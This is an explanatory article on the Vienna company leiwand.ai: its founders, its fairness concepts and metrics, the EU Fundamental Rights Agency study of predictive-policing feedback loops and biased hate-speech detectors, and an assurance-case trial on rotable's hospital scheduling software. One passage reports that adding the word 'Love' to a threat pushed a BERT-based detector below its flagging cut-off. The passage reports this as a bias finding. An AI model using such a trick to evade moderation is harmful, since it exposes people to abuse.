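# Rania Wazir and the founding and approach of leiwand.ai

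## Who founded leiwand.ai, and what does the company mean by trustworthy and fair AI?

leiwand.ai is a small company in Vienna that helps organisations design and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, so that the systems work as promised and do not put particular groups of people at a disadvantage. Rania Wazir, a mathematician and data scientist, and Gertraud Leimüller, an innovation consultant, founded it in January 2022. In 2025 the company's homepage, *We Make AI Trustworthy*, showed a team of nine, most of them data scientists and social scientists.

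The company works mainly on systems that make or prepare decisions about people, in fields such as hiring, health care, finance and public administration. Many of these systems learn from records of past decisions and can reproduce the inequalities in them. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and law enforcement. leiwand.ai also helps clients prepare to meet those requirements.

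### The two founders

Wazir came to AI from pure mathematics. Her CV from early 2022 lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Stanford (1995), with a thesis in statistics, and a doctorate from Brown University (2001) in arithmetic geometry, which uses geometry to study whole-number and fractional solutions of equations. She then held research posts at Brown and the University of Turin, spent two years at the firm Austria Card, and later taught mathematics at a private university in Vienna. She has worked as a freelance data scientist since 2017.

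Much of Wazir's freelance work dealt with language and politics. She specialised in natural language processing (software that analyses human language) and in monitoring social media. She collected and analysed offensive posts for Amnesty International Italy's *Barometro dell'Odio* ("hate barometer"), in projects on the 2019 European elections, online sexism and poverty during the pandemic. According to leiwand.ai's biography of her, *Rania Wazir, PhD*, the Amnesty work began in 2018 and aimed to investigate how Twitter and Facebook affect human rights. She also ran a volunteer programme at the Vienna Data Science Group that approached more than 20 charities and social enterprises to find uses for data science in their work. Since 2019 she has sat on Austria's standards committee for AI, and she represents the country in the European and international bodies that write AI standards. StandICT.eu,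 which funds experts for such work, lists her as a fellow.

Leimüller's background is less technical. *CV Gertraud Leimüller* (Leimüller, 2022) lists a doctorate in nutrition science from the University of Vienna and twelve years as an economics and science journalist at the newspaper *Salzburger Nachrichten*. In 2004 and 2005 she studied public administration at Harvard and took courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Eric von Hippel, who is known for his research on how users, not only manufacturers, come up with new products. In 2006 she founded winnovation, a consultancy for open innovation, which is the practice of developing products and policies with people outside the organisation, such as customers, researchers or firms from other industries.

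Wazir brought the ability to analyse and measure AI systems. Her stated aims for the company include "scientifically rigorous standards and safeguards" for AI and a field open to researchers from more varied backgrounds. Leimüller brought experience in involving outsiders while a product is still being developed. In the biography *Dr. Gertraud Leimüller*, she wants to bring open innovation into AI development, and calls development across disciplines "a prerequisite for truly trustworthy AI".

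### From joint projects to a company

Wazir and Leimüller worked together before they founded leiwand.ai. In 2021 they began fAIr by design, a three-year research project on how to develop AI that does not discriminate, funded by the Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG). The FFG project record lists winnovation as coordinator and Wazir's one-woman firm as a partner. Wazir led the technical side and Leimüller led the social science. Also in 2021, Wazir headed the consortium that studied bias in algorithms for the EU Fundamental Rights Agency.

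Wazir dates the company itself from 15 January 2022. Her CV from that time lists her as co-founder and managing director, and Leimüller's CV gives the same title for 2022, so the two seem to have started as joint managing directors. A short biography from the Austrian media institute IMA, *Rania Wazir*, already lists Wazir as chief technology officer. It mentions six years of freelancing, which would date it to around 2022 or 2023. By 2025 the homepage listed Leimüller as managing director and Wazir as chief technology officer. Wazir had been doing the technical job since fAIr by design, regardless of her title.

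In 2021 the founders also started an initiative called Trustworthy AI in Practice. The company's announcement, *Initiative*, credits leiwand.ai with launching it, although the company did not exist when the initiative began. Partners included the Vienna Business Agency and the Vienna Chamber of Commerce. The plan was to hold a workshop for each field in which the founders saw the most pressing need for trustworthy AI, then hold a conference in autumn 2022, and finally produce a charter in which organisations would commit to specific actions.

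The workshops ran online from January to May 2022, with 25 to 30 participants each. leiwand.ai invited developers, users, scientists, companies and public officials, along with representatives of the people affected by AI, such as workers' organisations for the session on hiring and patients' representatives for the one on health. The hiring workshop took place on 18 January, three days after the company's founding. Its report, *Trustworthy AI In Human Resources*, concludes that the use of AI in Austrian personnel departments was still at an early stage. Participants worried about unclear law, opaque algorithms, poor data and how little was known about what happens when a human intervenes in an AI decision. They also saw an opportunity, since an algorithm can reveal discrimination that would otherwise stay hidden in many separate human judgements.

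AI use was further along in health care. In *Healthcare needs trustworthy AI*, about the March workshop, the company describes it as well advanced in some cases and names integration into existing software as a common obstacle. The April workshop turned to the environmental impact of AI, including the trade-off between a large model's accuracy and the energy used to train it. In *AI is not yet green*, leiwand.ai reports that the Austrian debate on this had barely begun.

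The founders had first planned trade as the fourth theme, but the workshop in May dealt with AI as a colleague. The difficulty was getting employees to trust a system without trusting it so much that they stopped checking it. According to *How can AI become a trustworthy co-worker?*, the group wanted developers to use the development phase to study users' needs and decide how humans and machines would share the work.

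The organiser wrote these summaries from about six hours of discussion among people it had chosen, so they are better evidence of what the founders were hearing in 2022 than of the state of AI in Austria. All four end with nearly the same sentence, calling for more discussion among more stakeholders. The charter may have come to nothing, since leiwand.ai's later account, *Trustworthy AI in Practice*, gives the aim as identifying challenges, opportunities and action items, and doesn't mention the charter or the conference.

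### What "trustworthy" covers

The phrase "trustworthy AI" owes much of its currency in Europe to a group of experts whom the European Commission convened, and who published ethics guidelines in 2019. They set seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight: people can understand, supervise and overrule the system;
- technical robustness and safety: it works reliably and withstands faults and attacks;
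- privacy and data governance: it protects personal data, and its makers look after the quality of the data;
- transparency: people can find out that they are dealing with an AI system and how it reaches its results;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it does not disadvantage groups, and people of different abilities can use it;
- societal and environmental well-being: its makers count the effects on society and nature;
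- accountability: somebody answers for the results, and those affected can seek redress.

leiwand.ai's own early attempt was looser. In *Trustworthy AI*, a blog post that offers a working definition, the company concedes that no uniformly accepted definition exists and lists traits on which expert groups agree: transparency and explainability, reliability, fairness and non-discrimination, security, verifiability, and accountability. Human oversight, privacy and the environment are missing from that list, though the same post complains about invasive systems. The company has since moved to the expert group's version. It refers to that definition in *Trustworthy AI in 2030*, a report on a forecasting workshop, and a company chart that Leimüller showed in 2026 has seven properties that match the expert group's closely. The short formula has stayed the same throughout: AI that delivers what it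 promises, fairly.

The word "fairly" depends on two more terms, bias and discrimination. Bias is a systematic tendency of a system to err, or to produce different results for some groups of people. Discrimination is an unjustified disadvantage linked to a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. A speech recogniser that does worse for people with a heavy cold is biased, but this is unlikely to count as discrimination. If it does worse for people with a foreign accent, and an employer uses it to score job interviews, the bias may well amount to discrimination. In *AI Tech & Solutions*, leiwand.ai links the legal side to Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds that include sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. A data scientist can measure bias, but lawyers and courts decide whether it is discrimination,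 which also depends on what the system is for and whether a good reason justifies the difference.

The company's press page, *Newsroom*, says nobody can expect fair decisions from algorithms that learn from historical data and the biases in it. This explains one source of bias well, but there are others, such as a badly chosen target or a group too small for the system to learn much about.

### A design choice, and for how long

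leiwand.ai's most repeated claim is that trustworthy AI is "a design choice", not a label that a company can attach to a finished product. *Trustworthy AI* supports this mostly by example. The company writes that developers have built systems that supposedly detect a person's sexual orientation or emotions without asking why anyone should permit such insights, whether people agree with the goal, or whether the system does what its makers claim. The first two questions concern a system's purpose, which testing the finished product cannot fix, though such testing can answer the third quite well. In the post, Wazir cites the data scientists' adage that everyone except God must bring data, and suggests that developers should now provide this kind of evidence to show that their systems deserve trust.

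leiwand.ai holds that trustworthiness has to be pursued from a system's inception to its retirement, not only during design. Wazir and Mira Reisinger, a data scientist at the company, give reasons for this in *Integrating Fairness in AI Development*, a paper for a 2024 workshop on algorithmic fairness. They argue that ideas of fairness shift with social norms and technology, so a system that met everyone's expectations at launch may not meet them later. Continuous monitoring also lets an organisation find biased results before others do. One can add that the people who use a system change, so a test on last year's applicants is a poor guide to how it will treat a very different group next year.

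Leimüller's influence is clearest in the company's demand that many disciplines be involved. leiwand.ai says on its homepage that diverse streams of knowledge must shape any system that deals directly with people, and that its own team includes mathematicians, social scientists and philologists. Reisinger and Wazir, who warn that you think you know what fairness means until you ask others, give a more practical argument. They say that ethicists, community representatives and regulators can point to risks that developers miss, and that talking to them also helps a company learn whether its product meets a need in the market. They report that cooperation between social scientists, data scientists and client firms was beneficial in fAIr by design, but they already believed in the method and did not compare the project with one without it.

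The company also treats fairness as part of a product's quality. This may be its most useful idea commercially, since a firm with no budget for ethics usually has one for quality. In a webinar by Plattform Industrie 4.0, an Austrian association for digital manufacturing, Wazir argued that raw accuracy is often insufficient, and that it matters more whether a system reliably does its intended job while treating different user groups fairly (*7. Webinar AI Use Cases & Future Skills*). In an invented example, a system serves 1,000 people and is right for 950 of them, or 95 per cent. It is right for 891 of the 900 people in the majority, or 99 per cent, but for only 59 of the 100 people in the minority. The overall figure conceals how badly the system works for the minority.

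Reisinger and Wazir also write of balancing fairness with performance, which is in some tension with treating fairness as part of quality. The two views are compatible if quality has several parts that can conflict, as a car's safety and fuel economy do. In *Roadmap to Trustworthy AI*, leiwand.ai holds that every AI system in operation should be trustworthy, but the experts at its forecasting workshop expected that not all applications would carry a trustworthy label by 2030, because in some industries the benefit would not cover the cost.

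### Why fairness needs a metric for each context

Reisinger and Wazir draw their definition of fairness from a well-known survey by Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues, which describes fairness in decision-making as, ideally, the absence of prejudice or favouritism towards any individual or group based on inherent or acquired characteristics. This is broader than the law, which protects a list of characteristics. Engineers can't compute this definition directly, so they need a fairness metric, a number that compares a system's results across groups. Researchers have proposed many. Some compare the predictions for different groups, some check whether similar individuals get similar results, and others test whether the result would have changed if the person's sex or origin had been different.

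The metrics can contradict each other. In another invented example, which is not the company's, two groups of 100 people each apply for jobs. In group A 50 are qualified, and in group B 30 are. A system selects exactly the qualified applicants, so it makes no mistakes in either group, and a metric that compares error rates shows no gap. But the system selects 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, so a metric that compares selection rates shows a gap of 20 percentage points.

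Suppose the employer closes the gap by selecting the best 40 from each group. This makes the selection rates equal but causes the error rates to differ. In group A, the system now rejects 10 of the 50 qualified people (20 per cent) and accepts no unqualified people. In group B, it rejects no qualified people but accepts 10 of the 70 unqualified people (about 14 per cent).

No cleverer system can escape this. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people whom the system selects, and *f* the share of unqualified people whom it selects. The selection rate is then

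*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the selection rates differ by (*t* − *f*)(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>). This difference is zero only if both groups have the same share of qualified people or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the system is useless because it selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

The right fairness metric depends on facts outside the formula. Equal error rates are a reasonable demand if "qualified" means that a person passed a sound test of what the job requires. But if it means "resembles the people we hired before", the definition itself contains the old bias. A system can then reproduce that bias without any recorded errors, and the only sign of it will be in the selection rates. Priorities differ again when a hospital screens for a disease, because missing a patient usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

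This is why Reisinger and Wazir want developers and stakeholders to agree on the definition, the metrics and the acceptable thresholds for each system. A threshold is the largest gap they will tolerate, so whether the 20-point gap in the example passes depends on where they set it. The danger is that a company will choose whichever metric makes its product look best. Reisinger and Wazir make this harder by putting the choice at the start of a project, along with a decision on what to do if the system misses the threshold. It is still possible, because the company takes part in the decision and usually pays for the process.

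### Leimüller on public distrust

People may distrust an AI system even if it is fair. On 3 March 2026, Leimüller gave a short talk on this at a workshop of the Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG) in Vienna. The agenda, FFG's *Vernetzungsworkshop* (2026), lists her for ALAIT, the Austrian Lab for Artificial Intelligence Trust. Her two companies also take part in a research project on social trust in AI that runs from 2024 to 2027, according to FFG's *AI Trust Monitor*.

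Leimüller (2026), in *Vertrauenswürdige Technologie und der Mensch* ("Trustworthy Technology and People"), opened with a demonstration against AI held in London three days earlier. She described a paradox in which people use AI more and more, yet their trust in it is falling, particularly in developed countries.

Leimüller offered three causes of distrust, beginning with exaggerated expectations, which she illustrated with three stories that people tell about AI. In one, a superintelligence brings incredible growth, speeds up science and makes humans immortal. In another, a superintelligence causes upheaval and job losses and perhaps one day escapes control and wipes out humanity. In the third, AI is an overrated technology that will disappear again. Leimüller thus treats both the hopeful and the catastrophic accounts of superintelligence as narratives that feed distrust, along with the dismissal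 of AI. Her slides offer little to show that any of the stories is wrong. The stories are followed by a "hype cycle" chart from the consultancy Gartner, which tracks expectations around a technology and cannot be used to predict how capable it will become.

She also attributes distrust to a feeling of powerlessness, since technology is an instrument of power, access to it decides who gets to develop, and much of AI development happens behind closed doors. Her last cause is that the effects of a new technology show only as its use spreads. Her examples are bias against women, older people and migrants, a loss of critical thinking when people let machines think for them, and distortions in the labour market. This cause is closest to leiwand.ai's work and, unlike the others, would make the distrust partly deserved.

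She proposed European control over cloud services, chips and other infrastructure, and creating demand for trustworthy products through quality standards and guidelines for each industry. leiwand.ai has an obvious business interest in the second proposal, having already admitted in *Roadmap to Trustworthy AI* that the market was "still far from actively requesting" such products. She also called for better public understanding of AI. To show why it was needed, she claimed that even the best language models answer only half of knowledge questions correctly. That figure came from a 2025 paper, so it described models that were already becoming outdated when she spoke.

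## What did Wazir's bias study for the EU Fundamental Rights Agency find?

The study dates from 2021, before leiwand.ai existed, though the company lists it among its projects. It examined the use of AI to forecast where crimes will happen and to detect offensive posts online. In a computer simulation, crime forecasts concentrated police patrols in a few areas, even when those areas had no more crime than the rest. The speech detectors the researchers built for the study rated harmless sentences such as "I am Muslim" as offensive.

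The agency, an EU body based in Vienna, had chosen both topics. In October 2020 it advertised the contract in *Negotiated procedure for a middle value contract* (2020), asking for a simple simulation of feedback loops and an analysis of bias against minorities or women in hate speech detection or similar software. Wazir's consortium of data scientists, social scientists and lawyers won the contract. An article by leiwand.ai, also called *Bias in Algorithms*, lists Lena Müller-Kress of winnovation and Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna's law faculty among the consortium's members.

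The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights published the results in *Bias in Algorithms* on 8 December 2022. The agency designed the overall research, and the consortium carried it out. The agency then did further analysis and wrote the text. The experiments are therefore mostly the consortium's work, while the report's six "opinions" on what lawmakers should do are the agency's own.

### How a crime forecast can feed on itself

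Predictive policing software estimates where crime is likely, so that police can decide where to patrol. It learns from police records, which contain only the crimes that officers saw or somebody reported. When officers patrol the predicted areas, they see more crime there and miss more of it elsewhere, and their records are then used for the next forecast. The agency calls this feedback loop "runaway" when one area ends up with all the patrols regardless of the true crime rate.

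The result depends heavily on the rule for assigning patrols. In an invented example, not taken from the study, two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. Patrols record 10 new crimes in each round. If the police split the patrols in proportion to past records, they record 6 crimes in the first area and 4 in the second. The totals become 66 and 44. The first area's share stays at 60 per cent, so the original error persists but doesn't grow.

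If the police instead send every patrol to the area with more recorded crime, all 10 new crimes come from there. The totals become 70 and 40, then 80 and 40, and the first area's share rises to 64 and then 67 per cent. After ten rounds it is 80 per cent.

The proportional rule is stable here only because the two areas have equal crime. Let *s* be the share of patrols in the first area, and let *a* and *b* be the crime rates in the two areas. If the police learn of crimes only from patrols, the first area's share of new records is

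*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

When *a* equals *b*, this equals *s*, and nothing changes. When *a* is even slightly larger than *b*, this is larger than *s*, so the first area gains patrols with each update until it has nearly all of them. Reports from the public slow the shift, because victims and witnesses can report a crime whether or not a patrol was nearby.

### The policing simulations

The consortium generated data for an imaginary city. This let it set the true amount of crime, which nobody knows in a real city. Crimes occurred at fixed rates. Patrols observed some of them, and the public reported others. An algorithm used these records to forecast crime, and the forecast determined where patrols went next.

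The researchers varied the true crime rates, the reporting rates, how easily patrols could observe crime, the initial distribution of patrols and the algorithm. They took some values from real data, including a reporting rate of 20 per cent from German and Spanish surveys of crime victims. They also assumed about 200 crimes of a given type per month, in line with police figures for certain offences in Berlin, Madrid and Barcelona.

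The first simulation had two districts with equal crime, but 20 per cent of the patrols started in one and 80 per cent in the other. A rule that allocated patrols according to past records kept that split throughout. The researchers then replaced the rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine learning method that estimates probabilities from past frequencies. It sent every patrol to the second district after about 40 weeks.

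Naive Bayes produced a runaway loop even when the two districts started with equal crime and equal patrols. Which district ended up with all the patrols was random, and each did in five of the ten runs. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. Logistic regression, another common method, behaved the same way.

Patrols could also end up in the wrong place for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. When nobody reported crimes, all the patrols could go to the district with less crime if the crime there was easier to see. When the districts had almost equal crime but very different reporting rates, the district with slightly less crime received most of the patrols because its residents reported more. The agency is inconsistent about how large the difference in reporting rates has to be, giving "more than doubled" in one passage and 20 per cent or more in another.

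The second simulation used a more realistic model, which researchers including a co-founder of the American policing software firm PredPol published in 2011. In this model, one crime makes others nearby more likely, somewhat as one earthquake does with others. The consortium divided its simulated city into 25 cells and sent five times as many police to the five cells with the highest forecasts as to the others. True crime was the same everywhere, but those five cells started with higher recorded crime (50 per cent higher according to the main text, twice as high according to the technical annex). After 365 simulated days, the model's crime estimates had risen in the five cells and fallen in the rest, and they stayed that way through the second year.

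Even when the historical data matched the true crime rates exactly, the model still overestimated crime in the top cells after a year. A larger version with 138 cells, which used Berlin's car theft figures for 2019, gave the same result. Cleaning up old data may therefore not solve the problem. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a separate simulation in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*: the choice of model can create biased feedback loops even without biased data.

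### Overpolicing, underpolicing and the remedies

The agency uses "overpolicing" to mean a disproportionate police presence in an area relative to its true crime rate. Residents may face more stops, identity checks and searches of their homes. Underpolicing is the reverse, and leaves people more exposed to crime. Because police numbers are limited, too many patrols in one place usually mean too few in another. If the areas differ in ethnic make-up, a forecast based only on location can still disadvantage an ethnic group, which may amount to indirect discrimination. The agency's 2019 survey found that, in the previous year, police had stopped 22 per cent of people who considered themselves part of an ethnic minority, compared with 13 per cent of others.

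The agency proposes a combination of remedies:

- **More reporting by the public.** This gives the algorithm information that does not depend on where the patrols were. It requires trust, and a quarter of people who had not reported a burglary told the agency that they expected the police to do nothing.
- **Regularisation.** Developers add a mathematical restriction that keeps the model from making extreme predictions. If they make it too strong, the forecasts become useless.
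- **Downsampling.** The system gives crimes a set probability of entering its data, to offset the heavier patrolling of some areas. In the invented example, it could keep two-thirds of the crimes that patrols find in the first neighbourhood, which turns 6 and 4 new records into 4 and 4.
- **Training and review.** Police officers learn where the forecasts can fail, and people check the system throughout its use.

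Regularisation had "some success" in the simulations, but correcting the historical data alone did little. The agency gives no figures for how much each remedy helped, so the simulations are more useful for showing how feedback loops form than for comparing ways to stop them.

The simulations were also much simpler than real policing, as the agency stresses. They were fully automated, whereas real officers can question a forecast. The true crime rates stayed fixed, so patrols never deterred anyone, although preventing crime is the main reason for sending them. The consortium also assumed that police are five times as likely to detect a crime when they visit an area, and a different figure would change the speed of the loop. Car theft is an awkward test case too, since the agency notes that owners have an insurance reason to report it. The police would probably hear about most thefts wherever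 they patrolled, which should weaken the loop. The experiment shows that a loop can arise from ordinary methods and even from accurate data, but not how often this happens in real police forces.

### How the consortium tested speech detectors

Social media companies rely heavily on software to find hateful posts. Facebook found 96 per cent of the hate speech it acted on in early 2022 before any user reported it, up from 38 per cent in early 2018. Most such systems are proprietary, so the consortium could not test them. It built nine detectors of its own, three each for English, German and Italian.

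The training data came from real posts that people had labelled as offensive or not. For English, the researchers used more than 90,000 tweets labelled by crowdworkers. For German, they combined two collections of about 15,000 and 27,000 tweets. Only 2 per cent of the tweets in the larger collection were offensive. For Italian, they used about 40,000 of the roughly 108,000 Facebook and Twitter posts that Amnesty volunteers had labelled for the *Barometro dell'Odio*, the Amnesty project on which Wazir had worked.

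They built three types of detector for each language. The simplest used only the words in a post, ignoring their order. The next used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. The most advanced was adapted from a BERT-family language model, already trained on large amounts of text, that took the surrounding words into account.

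To test for bias, the researchers wrote nine sentence templates, such as "I am […]" and "I hate all […]", and filled the gaps with identity terms such as "Muslim", "Buddhist" or "European". They also varied the verbs and adjectives. This produced more than 7,300 English sentences, about half of which the team considered offensive. The German and Italian sets were each twice as large because nouns in those languages have masculine and feminine forms. The detectors made more than 110,000 predictions in total.

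The sentences were identical except for the identity term, so any difference in the predictions had to come from that term. The researchers compared false positives (harmless sentences flagged as offensive) and false negatives (offensive sentences missed) for each group. False positives can lead to censorship, and false negatives can leave people exposed to abuse.

### Harmless sentences, flagged

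In English, the detectors flagged on average 60 per cent of the harmless sentences with terms for Muslims, 51 per cent of those with "gay" and 38 per cent of those with "Jew". Most other groups had very low rates. On average, the detectors rated "I am Muslim" as 72 per cent likely to be offensive, compared with 11 per cent for "I am Buddhist" and 5 per cent for "I am Christian". "I am Jewish" averaged 33 per cent, but the language model alone rated it at 86 per cent. The same model rated "I am a lesbian" as 95 per cent likely to be offensive, almost entirely because of the word "lesbian".

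The reason is that words such as "Muslim" often appeared in posts that people had labelled as offensive, so the detectors learned to treat the words themselves as signs of offence. This also makes the detectors easy to fool. The English language model gave "Kill all Europeans" a 73 per cent probability of being offensive. When the researchers added the word "Love" at the end, the probability fell to 45 per cent, so the threat would not have been flagged at the usual cut-off of 50 per cent.

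The more advanced detectors drew on outside text, which reduced some biases and added others. In English, word embeddings lowered the false positive rate for several groups but raised it for "Jew". The direction of gender bias also differed between detectors. In German, the detector with word embeddings wrongly flagged 26 per cent of harmless sentences with masculine terms and 17 per cent of those with feminine terms, while the language model wrongly flagged 14 per cent with masculine terms and 17 per cent with feminine ones. Italian showed the same reversal. leiwand.ai's summary in *Bias in Algorithms* is therefore too simple when it says that hate speech detection more often rates content about women as offensive. Averaged over all the detectors, feminine terms raised the predicted offensiveness by only about one percentage point in German and three in Italian.

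The groups affected also differed by language. In Italian, average false positive rates ranged from 66 to 85 per cent for terms referring to Muslims, Africans, Jews, foreigners, Roma and Nigerians. In German, the results were worst for "refugee", and the language model flagged virtually every sentence containing it. But the German detectors did not flag "I am Muslim", which they rated at 21 to 23 per cent on average, depending on the gender of the noun.

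The English results also suggested a bias against African American English. Depending on the model, the detectors wrongly flagged 5.1 to 6.2 per cent of the harmless posts most likely to be in that dialect, compared with 3.3 to 3.8 per cent of those least likely to be. This evidence is weaker, because software cannot reliably recognise a dialect from short posts and the researchers did not know the writers' ethnic origin.

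### Weak tools in German and Italian

The table gives the share of correct predictions, first on ordinary posts and then on the invented sentences.

| Language | Words only | Word embeddings | Language model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 93% / 70% | 94% / 71% | 94% / 76% |
| German | 76% / 64% | 48% / 53% | 83% / 68% |
| Italian | 77% / 60% | 76% / 61% | 85% / 68% |

The German detector with word embeddings did barely better than random guessing, which would get about 50 per cent of the invented sentences right because about half were offensive. When the researchers retrained it ten times, its results varied widely, and they could not find out why. The German averages include this detector, so they are a weaker measure of bias in German than the individual results. The agency blames the gap between the languages on a lack of good data and software for German and Italian. In English,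 by contrast, the simplest detector was almost as accurate on ordinary posts as the language model, which needs far more computing power.

The performance of all nine detectors varied widely with the kind of text, and eight were less accurate on the invented sentences. Those sentences were short, lacked context and covered only groups the researchers had thought of. The researchers also decided which sentences were offensive, which people disagree about. The agency warns that the patterns may not apply to other detectors, and it did not measure how many real posts any platform wrongly removes.

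The detectors also date from 2021 and 2022. Developers can now use much larger language models, and the old error rates don't measure how these models treat the same sentences. The test can still be used because it needs only a system's outputs. Anyone can give a new model the same sentences, swap the identity terms and compare the results.

### Why there is "no quick fix"

Removing the bias is harder than finding it. If a group does receive more abuse, a detector trained on artificially neutral data may miss some of it. The agency suggests that flagging nearly every post that mentions Muslims could even be acceptable if well-trained people check each post before anyone removes it. The same error rate would be much more harmful in a system that deletes posts automatically.

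In the press release *Test algorithms for bias to avoid discrimination*, the agency's director, Michael O'Flaherty, said there was "no quick fix" and called for checks before and during use. The agency's opinions call for mandatory assessments, clearer rules on collecting sensitive data such as ethnic origin to test for bias, and better access to data for researchers. They also call for funding for language tools in all official EU languages. In *FRA Report on Use of AI in Predictive Policing and Offensive Speech*, Pingen (2023) describes the agency's report as a contribution to the debate on the AI Act, which was still a draft at the time.

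leiwand.ai draws the same conclusion in *Bias in Algorithms*: there is no quick fix, and every system needs a thorough evaluation of its effects on fundamental rights, with the involvement of those affected. The company sells such evaluations, but the speech results support it well. The bias changed with the language, the type of detector and even the gender of a noun, so a clean result for one system would have been a poor guide to the next.

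The company goes further and concludes that algorithmic decision systems in general are not suited to fully automated tasks. Two case studies cannot establish that, particularly when one is a simulation and the other used detectors nobody had deployed. The agency itself cites spam filters as an automated system that works relatively well.

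## How does the company design and audit AI systems for fairness?

leiwand.ai joins some projects while the software is still under development, to help the team work out what fairness requires. It also examines systems that already exist. Its design work relies on the assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a claim such as "this system is fair" into smaller claims, each with evidence behind it. The founders and their partners adapted the method in fAIr by design, the research project that preceded the company. Their best-documented trial was on software that schedules doctors' hospital training.

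### Services

In 2025 the company offered development support and help with conformity and impact assessments, according to *We Make AI Trustworthy*. A conformity assessment checks a system against set requirements, such as a technical standard or the EU AI Act. An impact assessment looks at how the system affects people, even where no standard sets a limit. The company also tests systems for bias.

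Wazir (2024), in *EU AI Act and Standards*, adds training to the list, including a 2023 workshop on generative AI for the medical publisher Springer Medizin. She also asks small firms which quality controls they already have, what their requirements and values are, and what is new about AI. A firm that already tests its software before each release can add fairness tests to that routine without setting up a separate ethics process. She refers mostly to technical standards for the answers. She was helping to write such standards herself, as editor of one international project on AI transparency and another on evaluating language software.

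### fAIr by design

The project ran from April 2021 to March 2024. According to *fAIr by design*, the project record published by its funder, FFG, developers had too few practical tools for catching discrimination before a product reached the market, and ordinary testing left out social, legal and ethical questions. Eight partners set out to develop a step-by-step process and a set of tools, and planned to work through five use cases in fields such as health care, media and human resources. The partners included two Viennese universities and the software firms rotable and Intact, whose products leiwand.ai also reviewed.

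leiwand.ai itself was not a listed partner. In *AI Tech & Solutions* it writes that "we initiated" the consortium, but the project was already nine months old when the company began. The founders, who took part through their other firms, can fairly claim the work as theirs, but it is a slightly generous entry in the company's own record.

### How an assurance case works

Safety engineers have used assurance cases since at least 1965. The computer scientist Marc Hauer explains how to use them for fairness in *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2024), his doctoral thesis at the University of Kaiserslautern-Landau. Hauer also helped to develop the process for fAIr by design.

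One of his examples is a system that assigns auditors to clients. The top claim is that the system is fair. A reasoning step divides this claim into sub-claims, such as that the schedule is stable, that nobody fares significantly worse than the others, and that auditors can challenge a decision. The case also records the context, the facts an outsider needs to follow the argument. In this example, auditors want to know their schedules early because some jobs take them far from home for days. Assumptions are what the argument takes for granted, such as that interviews with the auditors uncovered every aspect of fairness that matters to them.

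The team keeps dividing the sub-claims until evidence can support each one. In an invented continuation of the example, "nobody fares significantly worse" becomes "no auditor spends over 20 per cent more nights away than the average". The evidence is a count of hotel nights. If the average is 50 a year, the limit is 60, so an auditor with 65 disproves the sub-claim and leaves the main claim unsupported. Evidence can also be a document, such as a specification showing that the software has a complaints function.

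Reisinger and Wazir stress the role of the "challenger", a person who joins the development process to point out whatever is unclear and could lead to unfairness. The challenger doesn't need technical training. Someone who asks why the limit is 20 per cent, or why it counts nights rather than weekends, may be more useful than another programmer.

Hauer describes eight phases for building a case:

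1. Identify everyone who affects the software or feels its effects, including developers, customers and the people it makes decisions about.
2. Assemble a team from these groups, and interview those who cannot take part. Ethicists or lawyers may join, along with a facilitator who runs the process.
3. Set up a shared workspace, such as an online whiteboard, because the diagram can become very large.
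4. Have one person or a small group write a rough draft. Hauer suggests asking everyone about their concerns and giving each concern its own sub-claim.
5. Prepare the participants to work on the draft between meetings, and mark their changes so that the group can discuss them.
6. Meet regularly, ideally with two to four people at a time, to expand and question the argument.
7. Check which evidence exists, and colour the gaps so that everyone can see which claims still lack support.
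8. Revise the case when the software, its setting or the evidence changes.

Hauer prefers a facilitator who did not help to build the system, since a developer may be tempted to avoid discussing known problems.

### The rotable case

Doctors in training must spend fixed periods in several medical departments, often at different hospitals. Lisa Holzgruber planned these rotations for a Viennese hospital group before she founded rotable in 2020. In Innovation Origins' *Rotation planning in clinics made easier thanks to digitalization*, her co-founder Yannik Dues explains that a plan must satisfy regulations, the rules of each clinic and department and, ideally, the trainees' own wishes. Busy senior doctors usually do this planning. Dues expected rotable's software to cut the administrative work by up to 80 per cent.

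The project team interviewed trainees, doctors and hospital administrators about what would make such a plan fair. Seven aspects emerged:

- autonomy: planners take trainees' preferences seriously, and trainees can comment on the plan;
- stability: trainees can rely on staying at a hospital for a minimum period;
- low waiting times: everyone has the chance to finish training in roughly the same time;
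- long-term planning: trainees learn early enough where they will go next;
- non-discrimination: nobody is worse off because of gender, language or personal relations with doctors and planners;
- transparency: trainees have an idea of how a plan comes about, who influences it and what ensures its quality;
- control: everyone concerned can see statistics on how well the system meets these demands, and can comment on them.

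Computer scientists usually use "fairness" to mean only non-discrimination. A test that compared men with women would miss a system that treated both equally badly, for example by telling all trainees about their next hospital only a week in advance. The seven aspects can also conflict. If two trainees want the same post and the plan gives it to the one who has waited longer, it evens out waiting times but overrides the other trainee's preference.

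Seven people built the case: two from winnovation, who represented those affected; two technical experts from Wazir's firm; two from rotable, who knew the business; and Hauer, who facilitated. The team included no trainees and learned their views through the interviews and winnovation's interpretation of them. This is a weakness in a method that depends on hearing from everyone.

After two joint meetings to learn the method, the winnovation members drafted a case with a sub-claim for each aspect. They and Hauer then met every three weeks to merge similar branches, remove repetition and make the wording consistent. The technical experts joined these meetings later, once the main question was how to supply the evidence. Rotable then inspected the case, and the team adjusted it in two more meetings.

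The finished case had about 20 steps of argument, 70 sub-claims and 80 required pieces of evidence, about 30 of them distinct, so the same test result or document often had to support several claims. This saves work, but a single failed test can weaken several branches of the argument at once.

Rotable could not yet supply half of the evidence because its software lacked the necessary functions, such as a way for trainees to comment on their plans. About a quarter of the evidence concerned things nobody had originally planned to provide, such as statistics for the trainees. The two shares may overlap.

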